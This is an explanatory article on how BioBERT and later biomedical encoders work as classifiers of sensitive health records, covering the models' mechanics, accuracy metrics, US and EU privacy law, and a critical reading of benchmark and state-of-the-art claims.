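# BioBERT and other biomedical language models as classifiers of sensitive health records: performance and reliability

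## Encoders, classifiers and sensitive health records

BioBERT is a language model for biomedical text, released in 2019 by researchers at Korea University and the South Korean company Naver. It is an *encoder*, a model that reads a whole passage at once and turns it into numbers that a further layer can use to predict labels. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google published in October 2018. BioBERT is BERT with extra training on biomedical papers, and some of its successors were also trained on doctors' and nurses' notes. Together, these models are commonly called *biomedical encoders*.

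Researchers and hospitals use biomedical encoders as *classifiers*, programs that assign a text to one or more categories, usually with a score for each. A classifier might identify notes that mention self-harm, or withhold a page that a teenager's parents should not see. Biomedical encoders are small by current standards (BioBERT has about 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters), so a hospital can run one on its own machines without sending records elsewhere. Papers also report them as *state of the art*, meaning that they had the best published score on a given test set at a given time. For both reasons, they are a frequent choice for records on mental health, substance use, HIV or sexual health. However, a high test score implies reliable performance on such records only if several assumptions hold.

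### How an encoder turns a sentence into a label

In an invented example, a clinic note reads, "Pt reports ETOH daily since losing job; husband not aware." ETOH is clinical shorthand for alcohol. A classifier must label the line as current, past or no alcohol use.

The software first cuts the line into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 30,000 tokens. Common words stay whole, and the software splits words missing from the list into pieces that are on it. BioBERT keeps BERT's general-purpose list, so technical words are often split. *BioBERT* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Immunoglobulin", which becomes seven pieces. "ETOH" would probably be split too. The software also puts a special marker, CLS (short for "classification"), in front of every passage. BioBERT can take in at most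 512 tokens at once, which is ample for one line but too few for many complete notes.

Each token then becomes a vector, a row of 768 numbers in the standard-size BERT. The starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two text segments it belongs to (BERT can take a pair of texts, such as a question and a passage). The vectors pass through 12 layers, and in each layer every token's vector takes in information from the others by a step called *self-attention*. For each token the model computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

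a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the query vectors and the sum runs over every token m in the passage. The weights for token i add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ_j a(i, j) v_j, feeds into token i's new vector. Each layer does this 12 times in parallel with different learned queries and keys. After a few layers the vector for "ETOH" carries information about "daily" and "since losing job" as well as about alcohol.

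BERT differs from the GPT model that Devlin and colleagues compared it with because its sum covers the whole passage, to the left and to the right. In GPT, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which suits writing text. In the invented line, everything that marks the drinking as current comes after the word "ETOH". The "not" near the end applies to the husband's awareness, not to the drinking, and a program that merely looked for "not" near a drug word could easily get this wrong.

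The weights that produce the queries, keys and values come from *pretraining*, a first stage of training on unlabelled text. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and trained BERT to predict them from the rest. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and left the last 10% unchanged, because the marker never appears in later use and the model should not depend on it. They also trained the model to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. They used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. BioBERT starts from the finished BERT and continues pretraining on biomedical papers. To fill the gap in "Pt reports ___ daily since losing job", a model must have learned a lot about which words occur together, but the task does not involve alcohol use as a category, or confidentiality.

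Those come in with *fine-tuning*, further training on labelled examples of one task. The developers add an output layer, a grid of weights W with one row for each label. The model multiplies the final vector of the CLS marker, C, by each row to get one raw number z per label, and a function called *softmax* turns the raw numbers into positive scores that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

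If the raw numbers for the invented line were 3.0 for "current", 1.0 for "past" and 0.5 for "none", the scores would be 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07, and the classifier would answer "current". During fine-tuning, an optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the score of whichever label the human annotator chose. With three labels, the output layer adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, but the optimiser also adjusts all 110 million existing ones. Devlin and colleagues point out that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. The classifier therefore depends heavily on the labelled examples, including any mistakes in them. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BioBERT to classify relations between genes, diseases and chemicals in under an hour on a single graphics card.

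Softmax scores add up to 1 whatever the input, so even a cafeteria menu would receive a distribution over "current", "past" and "none". Because raising one label's score lowers the others, softmax fits a task with exactly one right answer. Where a note can be about both alcohol and HIV, developers usually give each label its own yes-or-no output. The 0.82 is calculated from learned weights, and a separate check is needed to tell whether lines with that score are classified correctly 82% of the time, a property called *calibration*.

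### What the accuracy figures measure

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes, of which 100 are sensitive. A classifier flags 100 notes, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not sensitive | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy*, the share of all notes that the classifier gets right, is (80 + 880) / 1,000, or 96%, even though the classifier misses a fifth of the sensitive notes. A program that never flagged anything would reach 90% on the same notes.

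*Recall*, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of sensitive notes that the classifier finds, here 80 / 100, or 80%. *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, which is also 80 / 100 here. *Specificity* is the share of harmless notes that the classifier leaves unflagged, 880 / 900, or about 98%. Precision depends heavily on how common sensitive notes are. If only 10 notes in 1,000 were sensitive, a classifier with the same recall and specificity would find 8 of them and raise about 22 false flags, so its precision would drop to 27%. A precision figure from a test set where half the examples are positive can therefore greatly overstate the classifier's precision on a ward where few notes are sensitive.

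The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. It is 0.80 for the sensitive notes and about 0.98 for the harmless ones. Papers often average F1 over categories, and the averaging method can change the number more than the choice of model does. *Macro* F1 is the plain average of the two categories' scores, here 0.89. *Weighted* F1 weights each category's score by its number of notes, which gives 0.96. *Micro* F1 pools all the decisions before computing the score. When every note gets exactly one label and every category is included, it equals accuracy, which is also 0.96 here. A paper could therefore correctly report the F1 of this classifier as 0.80, 0.89 or 0.96.

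All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a note. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sensitive note scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and readers can work out the order of only some of them from the table. The 80 sensitive notes above the threshold outrank the 880 harmless notes below it, and the 20 missed notes rank below the 20 false flags. The other pairs could go either way, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.78 to just under 1. A hospital also can't tell from a high AUROC how many sensitive notes it will miss at the threshold it uses.

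### Which records count as sensitive

A sensitive health record is one whose disclosure or misreading can do a patient particular harm. In mental health, the usual harm is stigma. *Impact of Electronic Health Records on Information Practices in Mental Health Contexts* (Kariotis, Prictor and colleagues, 2022), a review of 40 studies, cites evidence that people with diagnoses such as borderline personality disorder face stigma from health professionals, and that it affects their care. The review also found that clinicians sometimes water down sensitive details or keep them in a separate record, and that such details are regularly missing from the electronic record. This limits any classifier, because it cannot recover details that clinicians chose not to write down.

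The legal protection of a health record depends only partly on its content. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers nearly all identifiable information that providers and insurers hold and mostly treats all diagnoses alike, with an exception for psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps apart from the main record. The newly revised HIPAA Privacy Rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice to Congress from GAO, the federal audit office. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes the most relevant change, which gives providers 15 calendar days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for records, with one possible extension of 30 days. Staff will therefore have less time to read through a record before releasing it. Providers must comply within 180 days of the effective date, by July 2027.

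A stricter regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, governs records of treatment for substance use disorder. It binds treatment programs, their vendors and other lawful holders of the records (Reed Smith). A 2024 amendment brought it closer to HIPAA. Patients can now give a single consent for treatment, payment and healthcare operations, and organisations covered by HIPAA may pass the records on under HIPAA's rules (ICD10monitor, *Important HIPAA Changes You Should Know About*). Civil enforcement began on 16 February 2026 (Ropes & Gray, 2026). *STRENGTHENING CRITICAL PROTECTION FOR SENSITIVE SUBSTANCE USE DISORDER INFORMATION* (Stollings, 2026) summarises guidance the government added in September on how Part 2 applies to people who face Medicaid's new community engagement requirements. Part 2 protects a record because of where it comes from, so it covers the invented line about daily drinking if an addiction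 clinic wrote it, but normally not if a family doctor wrote the same words.

Reproductive health shows how quickly the categories of sensitive records can change. A 2024 HIPAA rule gave it extra protection, but a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down in June 2025 and the government did not appeal, according to HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*. Bricker Graydon's *Updates to HIPAA Notice of Privacy Practices Required by February 16, 2026* now recommends that health plans remove the rule's provisions from their policies. State law still matters, especially for minors. HIPAA generally gives parents access to a minor's record, but adolescents can consent to some reproductive care without their parents and may be entitled to keep some mental health and substance use treatment confidential from them. The details differ by state.

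European law defines sensitive health data more broadly. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation puts all data concerning health in a special category, whether the record describes a sprained ankle or an HIV test, together with data on sex life and sexual orientation. It forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of care.

In *Prevalence of Sensitive Terms in Clinical Notes Using Natural Language Processing Techniques*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how common sensitive terms were in notes at a children's hospital in Columbus, Ohio. They began with 27 keywords in four categories: substance use, mental health, reproductive health and home environment. They then used a program trained on about 93 million of the hospital's notes to find related words, abbreviations and misspellings, such as "etoh" and "alchol" for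 "alcohol". Two clinicians reviewed the 1,142 distinct suggestions and kept 781. The team searched for exact matches in all 1,338,297 notes of the selected types written by physicians and nurse practitioners in 2019 for patients up to the age of 21.

At least one of the terms appeared in 501,762 notes (37.5%). Mental health terms appeared in about 19% of notes, reproductive health and substance use terms in about 14% each, and home environment terms in about 7%. The share of notes with at least one term was above 80% in pain management, child abuse, gynaecology and behavioural health clinics, and still 44% in primary care. In notes from the first year of life, substance use and reproductive health terms were the most common, most likely because these notes record the mother's history. A hospital therefore cannot protect all of this information by restricting access only to psychiatric notes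 or teenagers' notes.

Not all of the 37.5% of notes that contained a search term need protecting. The search counted a term even where the note denied it ("no suicidal ideation"), and the most frequent substance use term was "tobacco". "Partners" counted as a reproductive health term, though it also appears in phrases such as "partners with teachers to assess behavior at school". Lee and colleagues state that a term by itself does not make a note confidential. For comparison, they cite a paediatric institution where clinicians flagged only 2.3% of notes as sensitive by hand, and 16% of those had no discernible sensitive content. Hand flagging probably misses many sensitive notes, and the word search certainly catches too many others. Identifying the sensitive notes more accurately requires reading words in context, which encoders are designed to do, so using one here is reasonable, although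 this doesn't yet show that it works.

### Two different jobs

Classifying sensitive records can mean two different tasks. In the first, the classifier predicts something from a sensitive record, such as whether a psychiatric note describes a suicide attempt or whether a patient currently drinks. In the second, the classifier decides whether the record is sensitive, so that someone can withhold it, redact it or route it differently. For the invented line, the first task would produce an answer like "current alcohol use", and the second an answer like "do not show this to the husband".

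Two careful readers can usually tell from the text whether a note describes current drinking. Whether the note is confidential also depends on the patient's age, state law, the clinic that wrote it and who is asking to see it, and much of this information isn't in the note. For example, a mother knows her own HIV status, but its mention in her baby's chart may need to be kept from another guardian, or from the child fifteen years later. A model given only the text can at best flag notes for a decision that requires more information.

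Errors also have different consequences in the two tasks. Missing a suicide attempt may leave a patient without help, while missing a confidential note may expose it to the wrong person, which cannot be undone. Wrongly flagging a note as confidential can also cause problems, because US rules against "information blocking" now limit when providers may withhold electronic records. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about the other, even with the same model and notes.

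### From "state of the art" to "reliable"

A hospital that picks BioBERT or one of its successors for sensitive records because the model is state of the art relies on a chain of premises, most of them unstated. Some bear on whether a biomedical encoder is the right choice among the available tools, others on whether it is good enough to use at all. The two can come apart: the best available classifier may still miss too many notes, and a second-best one may be perfectly adequate for a modest job. Spelled out, the premises are these:

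1. Specialised pretraining helps. A model trained on biomedical or clinical text classifies such text better than a general one of the same kind.
2. Benchmark scores show this gain, and are not an effect of how researchers built the tests or chose the comparisons.
3. The gain carries over from the short passages in most benchmarks to whole records.
4. No alternative does better, whether a list of keywords, a simpler statistical model or a large language model working from written instructions.
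5. Accuracy holds for sensitive subjects, at hospitals that supplied no training data, and for all groups of patients.
6. The scores can guide decisions, such as which notes a person must read before release.
7. The model does not expose the patients whose records went into its training.

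## What pretraining on biomedical text adds

The cleanest test of the first premise would compare two encoders that differ only in their pretraining text. Most published comparisons don't do this, because developers of biomedical encoders tend to change the starting weights, the vocabulary and the length of training along with the text. A difference in score can therefore have several causes, and knowing how each encoder was built helps to tell them apart.

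### BioBERT's recipe

Lee and colleagues made BioBERT by continuing BERT's pretraining on 4.5 billion words of abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and 13.5 billion words from PubMed Central, an archive of full papers. Together, these collections contain more than five times as many words as BERT's original pretraining text.

Each training step used 192 passages of 512 tokens, or 98,304 tokens in total. BioBERT v1.0 had 200,000 steps on abstracts and 270,000 on full papers, and took more than ten days to train on eight graphics cards. Version 1.1 had a million steps, all on abstracts, and took nearly 23 days. Those million steps covered about 98 billion tokens, so the model processed each abstract many times.

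The "BioBERT" in later comparisons is often v1.1, which was not pretrained on full papers. In *BioClinical ModernBERT*, a paper on a newer encoder, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) list both abstracts and full papers as BioBERT's training text but test v1.1.

Lee and colleagues also pretrained versions of BioBERT on different amounts of PubMed text, each for 200,000 steps, and tested them on three datasets in which the model marks the names of diseases, genes or chemicals. One billion words already worked well, and scores mostly kept rising up to the full 4.5 billion. More pretraining steps also improved scores on these datasets.

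More pretraining steps do not improve results on every task. On two datasets where the model classifies sentences by whether they link a gene to a disease, the version pretrained on abstracts for 200,000 steps had F1 scores of 81.6 and 84.4, while the version pretrained on them for a million steps had 79.8 and 79.7. The million-step version's score on the second dataset is also below plain BERT's 84.6, although scores on that dataset are unstable because it has only 355 labelled relations. Still, the case for longer pretraining is weaker for classifying sentences, which is closer to what a hospital wants from a classifier than marking gene names.

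### The cost of a general vocabulary

BioBERT uses BERT's token list, which splits "Immunoglobulin" into "I", "mm", "uno", "g", "lo", "bul" and "in". None of these pieces has a medical meaning by itself, so the model has to learn the meaning of the combination, and the word takes up seven places in the input. Lee and colleagues kept the list so that they could reuse BERT's weights and developers could swap one model for the other. They also argued that the model could still learn new words from their pieces.

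Gu, Tinn and colleagues at Microsoft Research questioned that choice in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2021). BERT's vocabulary contains "diabetes", "insulin" and "lithium" as whole words, but it splits "naloxone", the antidote for opioid overdose, into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e". Gu and colleagues built a new vocabulary from PubMed abstracts, which shortened the inputs in their test datasets by 15% to 28%. The reduction could well be smaller for hospital notes, which are full of abbreviations and misspellings that are rare in published abstracts.

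BERT's learned token vectors can't be reused as they are with a new token list, so the team trained PubMedBERT from random weights on 14 million abstracts (3.2 billion words). They also changed the hidden-word task to always hide whole words. A model can fill in a missing "xon" in "naloxone" from the spelling, but it needs the rest of the sentence when the whole word is missing.

Gu and colleagues compared the models on BLURB, their own collection of 13 datasets drawn from biomedical papers. PubMedBERT averaged 81.2, BioBERT 80.3 and plain BERT 76.1. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, they also trained a version that started from BERT and kept its vocabulary, but used the same whole-word masking as PubMedBERT. It averaged 80.0, so the new vocabulary and training from scratch together appear to add 1.2 points.

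Most of those 1.2 points come from one small dataset. BLURB averages scores across six types of task. One type is question answering, which has two datasets, and one of these has a test set of 140 yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 76.4% to 87.6%, which accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.2 points. When the team used the PubMed vocabulary but pretrained on general-domain text and then on PubMed, the average was 80.0, slightly below BioBERT's 80.3. The biomedical vocabulary clearly makes inputs shorter, but it has only a small effect on accuracy for most tasks, so a hospital has little reason to reject BioBERT because of its vocabulary.

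### Papers and patient notes

BioBERT's pretraining text included no patient records. Journal abstracts use full sentences and define their abbreviations, while a line in a clinical note such as "Pt reports ETOH daily since losing job" does neither. One would therefore expect pretraining on real notes to help more with notes than pretraining on papers does.

Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, tested this with about 2 million notes from MIMIC-III, a public, de-identified dataset of intensive care patients at one Boston hospital. They continued pretraining plain BERT and BioBERT on these notes, then compared the resulting models with the originals. In MedNLI, a model judges whether one clinical statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the two i2b2 tasks, it marks medical concepts and events in hospital notes.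 MedNLI is scored by accuracy and the i2b2 tasks by F1.

| Pretraining text | MedNLI | i2b2 2010 | i2b2 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text only (BERT) | 77.6 | 83.5 | 75.9 |
| General text, then papers (BioBERT) | 80.8 | 86.5 | 78.9 |
| General text, then notes | 80.8 | 86.4 | 78.5 |
| General text, papers, then notes | 82.7 | 87.2 | 78.9 |

Pretraining on biomedical papers alone added about three points on each of the three tasks, even though they all use clinical text. Lee and colleagues found a similar gain on their version of the 2010 task, from 84.1 to 86.7. Pretraining on clinical notes alone did no better than pretraining on papers alone, and adding notes after papers added between 0 and 1.9 points. On MedNLI, 1.9 points is about 27 of the 1,422 test pairs.

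This does not show that papers are as useful as notes, because the amounts of training were very different. Alsentzer and colleagues trained for 150,000 steps, each using 32 passages of at most 128 tokens. That is at most 614 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the number used to train BioBERT v1.1. On the other hand, two of their five tasks draw on MIMIC notes that were also in the pretraining text. They did not remove the overlap, which they expected to have a negligible effect. Pretraining on notes did not improve results on two further tasks, both about finding names and other identifying details.

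Training on clinical notes can also undo some of what a model learned from papers. On the BLURB literature tasks, Gu and colleagues measured an average of 77.3 for the version of Alsentzer's model that started from BioBERT, compared with 80.3 for BioBERT and 76.1 for plain BERT. The extra training on notes therefore removed most of BioBERT's advantage on these tasks.

A hospital that reads about "ClinicalBERT" should check which model is meant. *BERT-based Ranking for Biomedical Entity Normalization* (2019) lists three sets of models with that name, all trained on MIMIC-III. One set is Alsentzer's, and another team trained its model on a random sample of only 100,000 notes.

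Hamnett, Igwezeke and colleagues (2026) compared that smaller-sample model, which they call ClinicalBERT, with other encoders in *CaresAl at CT-DEB'26*. They used trial descriptions from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov to predict which clinical trials had an elevated rate of dosing errors. Each encoder turned four text fields into vectors, and logistic regression, a simple statistical model, predicted the outcome from those vectors and a few facts about the trial's design. They did not fine-tune the encoders for the task, so the results depend more on pretraining.

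BioBERT had an AUROC of 0.794 on the 6,316 validation trials, against 0.764 for ClinicalBERT. Hamnett and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' training text, because registry entries resemble papers more than they resemble intensive care notes. The direction of the gap agrees with the BLURB results, where training on notes also hurt performance on literature. However, PubMedBERT, which was trained entirely on PubMed abstracts, reached only 0.775, so a good match in text is evidently not enough to reach BioBERT's score.

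The gap is also small relative to the uncertainty. About 4.6% of the training trials were positive. If the validation set has a similar share, it contains about 290 positive trials, and each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.016. The study gives no confidence interval for the difference between encoders and uses a single split of the data for this comparison. Its result is a reason to test a literature model and a notes model side by side on the hospital's own text rather than assume the one labelled "clinical" will do better.

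### Larger and newer recipes

The University of Florida and the chip company Nvidia released GatorTron in 2022, in versions with 345 million to 8.9 billion parameters. The largest has about 80 times as many parameters as BioBERT. They trained GatorTron from scratch on more than 90 billion words, over 82 billion of which came from the university's own de-identified clinical notes. Because the model size, the vocabulary and the source of the notes all differ from BioBERT's, comparing the two models cannot show how much the notes contributed.

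BioClinical ModernBERT allows a cleaner comparison. Its starting point is ModernBERT, a general encoder from 2024 that developers trained on two trillion tokens. ModernBERT has a larger token list than BERT (50,368 entries) and can take in 8,192 tokens at once. Sounack and colleagues continued its pretraining in two phases:

1. In the first phase they mixed 50.7 billion tokens of papers and abstracts with 2.8 billion tokens from 20 clinical datasets, and went through the mixture three times. The software hid 30% of the tokens.
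2. In the second phase they used only the clinical datasets, again three times, hid 15% of the tokens, and gradually reduced the size of the weight updates.

The first phase included clinical text to keep the model from losing its biomedical knowledge in the second, and this seems to have worked. The standard-size model's score on ChemProt, a task based on PubMed abstracts, fell only from 90.2 to 89.9 during the clinical phase. By contrast, Alsentzer's model scored 1.2 points below BioBERT on the same task. Although the clinical text comes from 20 datasets, over 95% of it is MIMIC notes from one Boston hospital.

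In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) switched ModernBERT's training task to predicting each next token from the tokens before it, as GPT models do, then returned to hidden-word training for a tenth as long. The model learns from every position during next-token prediction, whereas hidden-word training uses only the 15% or 30% of tokens that the software picks.

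Touchent and de la Clergerie compared each model with a control trained on the same text with the same amount of computation, but using hidden-word training throughout. The detour raised the average score by 0.3 to 0.8 points across 11 English tasks and by 1.2 to 2.8 points across eight French tasks. In the standard-size French model, the benefit depended on changes to the first eight layers. When the researchers froze those layers during the detour, the average fell from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the control's 58.9.

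They attribute the smaller English gain to the starting model, because ModernBERT's general training text probably already included biomedical papers and the French starting model's did not. If this is right, specialised pretraining will matter less as general encoders train on broader text, and BioBERT's gain over the BERT of 2018 is a poor guide to what such pretraining adds today.

### The same architecture with and without biomedical text

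ModernBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT share an architecture and a vocabulary, so a difference in their scores mostly reflects BioClinical ModernBERT's additional pretraining. Sounack and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same tasks. In ChemProt, the model classifies the relation between a chemical and a protein. In the change-of-state task, it marks the words in chest X-ray reports that describe what has changed and where. In the social history task, which is the closest to sensitive records, it marks details of alcohol, tobacco and drug use, along with sexual history, infectious disease and living situation. Each score is the median F1 of five runs.

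| Task | Test examples | ModernBERT | BioClinical ModernBERT | Gain | Gain with large versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 16,943 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Change-of-state | 152 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Social history | 55 | 53.1 | 58.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

The ChemProt gain can be treated as noise in practice. It amounts to about 70 of almost 17,000 examples, and the score changed by nearly as much between the two phases of BioClinical ModernBERT's training. BioBERT, at 89.5, ties with the general ModernBERT on ChemProt.

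The gain on change-of-state is about one point. The specialised model was ahead at both sizes, which is some evidence that the effect is real. But the test set has only 152 sentences, averaging 23 tokens each, and Sounack and colleagues do not report how much the five runs varied. A one-point gain on so little text could easily shrink or disappear on another sample.

The only large gain is on social history, and its size is very uncertain. The 55 test passages contain about 2,500 tokens, spread over 51 possible labels. The large specialised model scored 57.1, below the smaller one's 58.5, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean little on this test. Touchent and de la Clergerie also tested the standard-size BioClinical ModernBERT and got 56.0, using the mean over runs instead of the median. They again got 53.1 for ModernBERT, so their results show a gain of 2.9 points, about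 half the original estimate.

Another reason for caution about the 5.4 points is that the social history passages come from MTSamples, a public collection of sample medical transcriptions that is also one of the 20 datasets in BioClinical ModernBERT's pretraining. The model had therefore probably trained on the test passages, though without their labels. It would not have this advantage on a hospital's new notes. Touchent and de la Clergerie's own standard-size models, whose listed training sources do not include MTSamples, scored between 54.2 and 55.7, only 1.1 to 2.6 points ahead of the general ModernBERT.

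Results were similar on their wider set of 11 English tasks. BioClinical ModernBERT averaged 77.0 and ModernBERT 74.9, but more than half of that difference comes from one task on whole notes. On the other ten tasks, the average gain is 1.1 points.

A clear gain on public test sets may not carry over to a provider's own records. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built French medical encoders at Doctolib, a healthcare software company. For training text, they selected web pages dense in medical terms, rather than relying on papers or hospital notes, and had a large language model rewrite some of them. On a public test of French text from the medical literature, their DoctoBERT scored 62.5 and the general French encoder CamemBERT scored 56.2. On a private task of marking medical details in real consultation summaries and patient-record entries, they scored 78.5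 and 78.4.

All 11 encoders that Huang and colleagues tried on the private task scored between 77.3 and 79.4. CamemBERT outscored three of the four existing French medical encoders, and BioBERT, which had no French pretraining, scored 78.0. On that task, the labelled examples probably mattered far more than the choice of pretraining text.

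## How state-of-the-art results are established

A state-of-the-art claim applies to one version of a model, one metric and one test set, and compares the model only with earlier systems that its developers could find in print. The claim may not hold if any of those details changes. The best score can also still be low. On JNLPBA, a dataset for marking the names of genes and proteins, the best earlier system that BioBERT was compared with had an F1 of only 78.6.

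The second assumption a hospital makes is that benchmark scores reflect a real advantage rather than the choice of tests and comparisons. The BioBERT paper reports its results in enough detail to check this for BioBERT.

### BioBERT's three headline gains

Lee and colleagues report in their abstract that BioBERT improved F1 by 0.62 points in entity recognition (marking the names of diseases, drugs, genes or species) and by 2.80 points in relation extraction (deciding whether a sentence links two named things). In question answering, it improved *mean reciprocal rank* by 12.24 points. For each question, the model ranks its candidate answers and scores 1 if the first is right, 1/2 if the first right answer comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all questions, multiplied here by 100.

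All three gains are measured against the best earlier systems, not plain BERT. Those systems had different designs, so the gains combine the effect of biomedical pretraining with the effect of switching to BERT. The tables also include results for plain BERT, so readers can separate the two effects.

| Task | BioBERT version | BioBERT vs earlier best | BERT vs earlier best | BioBERT vs BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
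| Entity recognition (9 datasets) | v1.1 | +0.62 | −2.01 | +2.63 |
| Relation extraction (3 datasets) | v1.0, abstracts only | +2.80 | +0.91 | +1.89 |
| Question answering (3 datasets) | v1.1 | +12.24 | +7.00 | +5.24 |

The paper gives no average for BERT on relation extraction. Weighting the three datasets by the number of relations tested reproduces the published 2.80, and the same weights give 0.91 for BERT.

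The last column is the one that bears on specialised pretraining, and for entity recognition it is more favourable to BioBERT than the headline. The relation extraction result is much weaker than it looks, because all of the gain over earlier systems comes from one dataset:

| Dataset | Earlier best | BERT | BioBERT v1.0, abstracts only | BioBERT v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD (genes and diseases) | 83.9 | 79.3 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
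| EU-ADR (genes and diseases) | 85.3 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| CHEMPROT (chemicals and proteins) | 64.1 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 76.5 |

BioBERT version 1.1, which produced the headline figure, scored below the previous best on GAD and EU-ADR. It beat the previous best on CHEMPROT by 11.1 points, but plain BERT had already beaten it by 9.6, so biomedical pretraining added only 1.4 points. Version 1.1's low score on EU-ADR comes mainly from missed relations, as its recall was 83.6%, compared with 96.6% for BERT.

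BioBERT's reported results come from several versions of the model, so a hospital that downloads one version does not get all of them. The headline figures for entity recognition and question answering come from version 1.1, which gained only 2.07 points in relation extraction, less than the headline figure for that task. Lee and colleagues also state that BioBERT had the highest F1 on two of the three relation datasets. Version 1.1 achieved one of these scores, and a version pretrained on full papers without the abstracts achieved the other. BioBERT beat the earlier best on six of nine entity datasets, but version 1.1 did so on only five, and the sixth result, on Species-800, came from version 1.0.

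BioBERT's 0.62-point lead in entity recognition depends on how the scores are averaged. Lee and colleagues weight the datasets by size, and BC4CHEMD, a set of chemical names on which BioBERT did well, has about 40% of all the annotations. By the plain mean of the nine scores, BioBERT v1.1 is slightly behind the earlier systems, at 85.99 against 86.10. This reversal comes from LINNAEUS, a dataset of species names where BioBERT trailed by 5.3 points. The earlier system tested on LINNAEUS had extra, automatically labelled training data and a different split between training and test text. Without LINNAEUS, BioBERT's plain mean is 0.54 points higher than that of the earlier systems.

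In question answering, BioBERT v1.1 ranked the right answer first for 183 of 472 questions, compared with 157 for BERT. The gain is substantial, but the task is to find a short phrase in a passage from a paper, which has little in common with deciding whether a note is sensitive.

Only one of the 15 datasets, 2010 i2b2/VA, consists of clinical notes. Despite its gain over plain BERT, BioBERT v1.1 scored 86.73 on that dataset, below the previous best of 86.84. None of the 15 tasks involved classifying a whole patient record.

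### How far chance can move a score

If a model labels 85% of EU-ADR's 355 relations correctly, a different sample of 355 similar sentences would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The usual 95% interval for an accuracy p measured on n items is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is 85% plus or minus 3.7 points. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 4,900 items. The formula is only a rough guide for F1, which depends heavily on the positive items and so often varies more. It also assumes independent items, while several test sentences may come from the same abstract or the same patient, and this usually widens the true interval.

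Two models tested on the same items share some of this luck, so looking at the items on which they disagree gives a more precise comparison. In an invented example with 355 items, model A is right and model B wrong on 22, and the reverse is true on 18. Model A leads by four items, or 1.1 points, but the interval is about 3.5 points either way, so the lead could easily be chance. This calculation needs item-by-item results, which published tables of F1 scores do not contain.

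Lee and colleagues write that BioBERT "significantly outperforms" earlier systems, but they report no significance tests, confidence intervals or repeated runs. On GAD and EU-ADR they used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and rotating until every part had served as the test set. This uses every example for both training and testing, but the datasets are still small.

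Some of the results are convincing. An 11-point gain on CHEMPROT, which has 3,458 test relations, is far too large to be explained by sampling error. BioBERT v1.1 also beat BERT on all nine entity datasets, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times if the two models were equally good. The small differences on single datasets, including the 0.11 points on clinical notes, are not convincing.

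Training adds a second source of randomness. Fine-tuning starts the output layer from random weights, so the same model fine-tuned twice gets two different scores. Gu and colleagues therefore averaged five runs on most datasets and ten on the three smallest. *The Effects of In-domain Corpus Size on pre-training BERT* (2022) pretrained encoders on 4, 8 and 12 gigabytes of biomedical text and tested them on classifying cancer abstracts, where they scored 81.1, 82.5 and 81.4. Adding text is unlikely to raise the score and then lower it by that much, so differences of about a point on this test are probably noise.

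### BLUE and BLURB

Early developers each picked their own datasets, which made their models hard to compare. Peng, Yan and Lu (2019), in *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, proposed a common benchmark called BLUE, which has ten datasets, four of them clinical, and ranks models by their unweighted average score. BioBERT averaged 80.5. The paper's own encoders averaged 82.2 when pretrained on PubMed abstracts and 82.3 when pretrained on MIMIC notes as well. The paper came out in June 2019, three months before BioBERT's journal article, so BioBERT had lost the top place on BLUE before its formal publication.

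The ranking of Peng and colleagues' two best models depends on BIOSSES, a sentence-similarity dataset with 20 pairs in its test set. Their four encoders scored between 75.1 and 91.6 on it, and Peng and colleagues describe the results as unstable. Without BIOSSES, the model trained only on abstracts moves ahead, 81.4 to 81.3.

Although the total scores were nearly tied, the model that had trained on clinical notes was ahead by an average of 1.5 points on the four clinical datasets and behind by 0.7 on the six literature datasets. A hospital would do better to look at the four clinical scores rather than the total.

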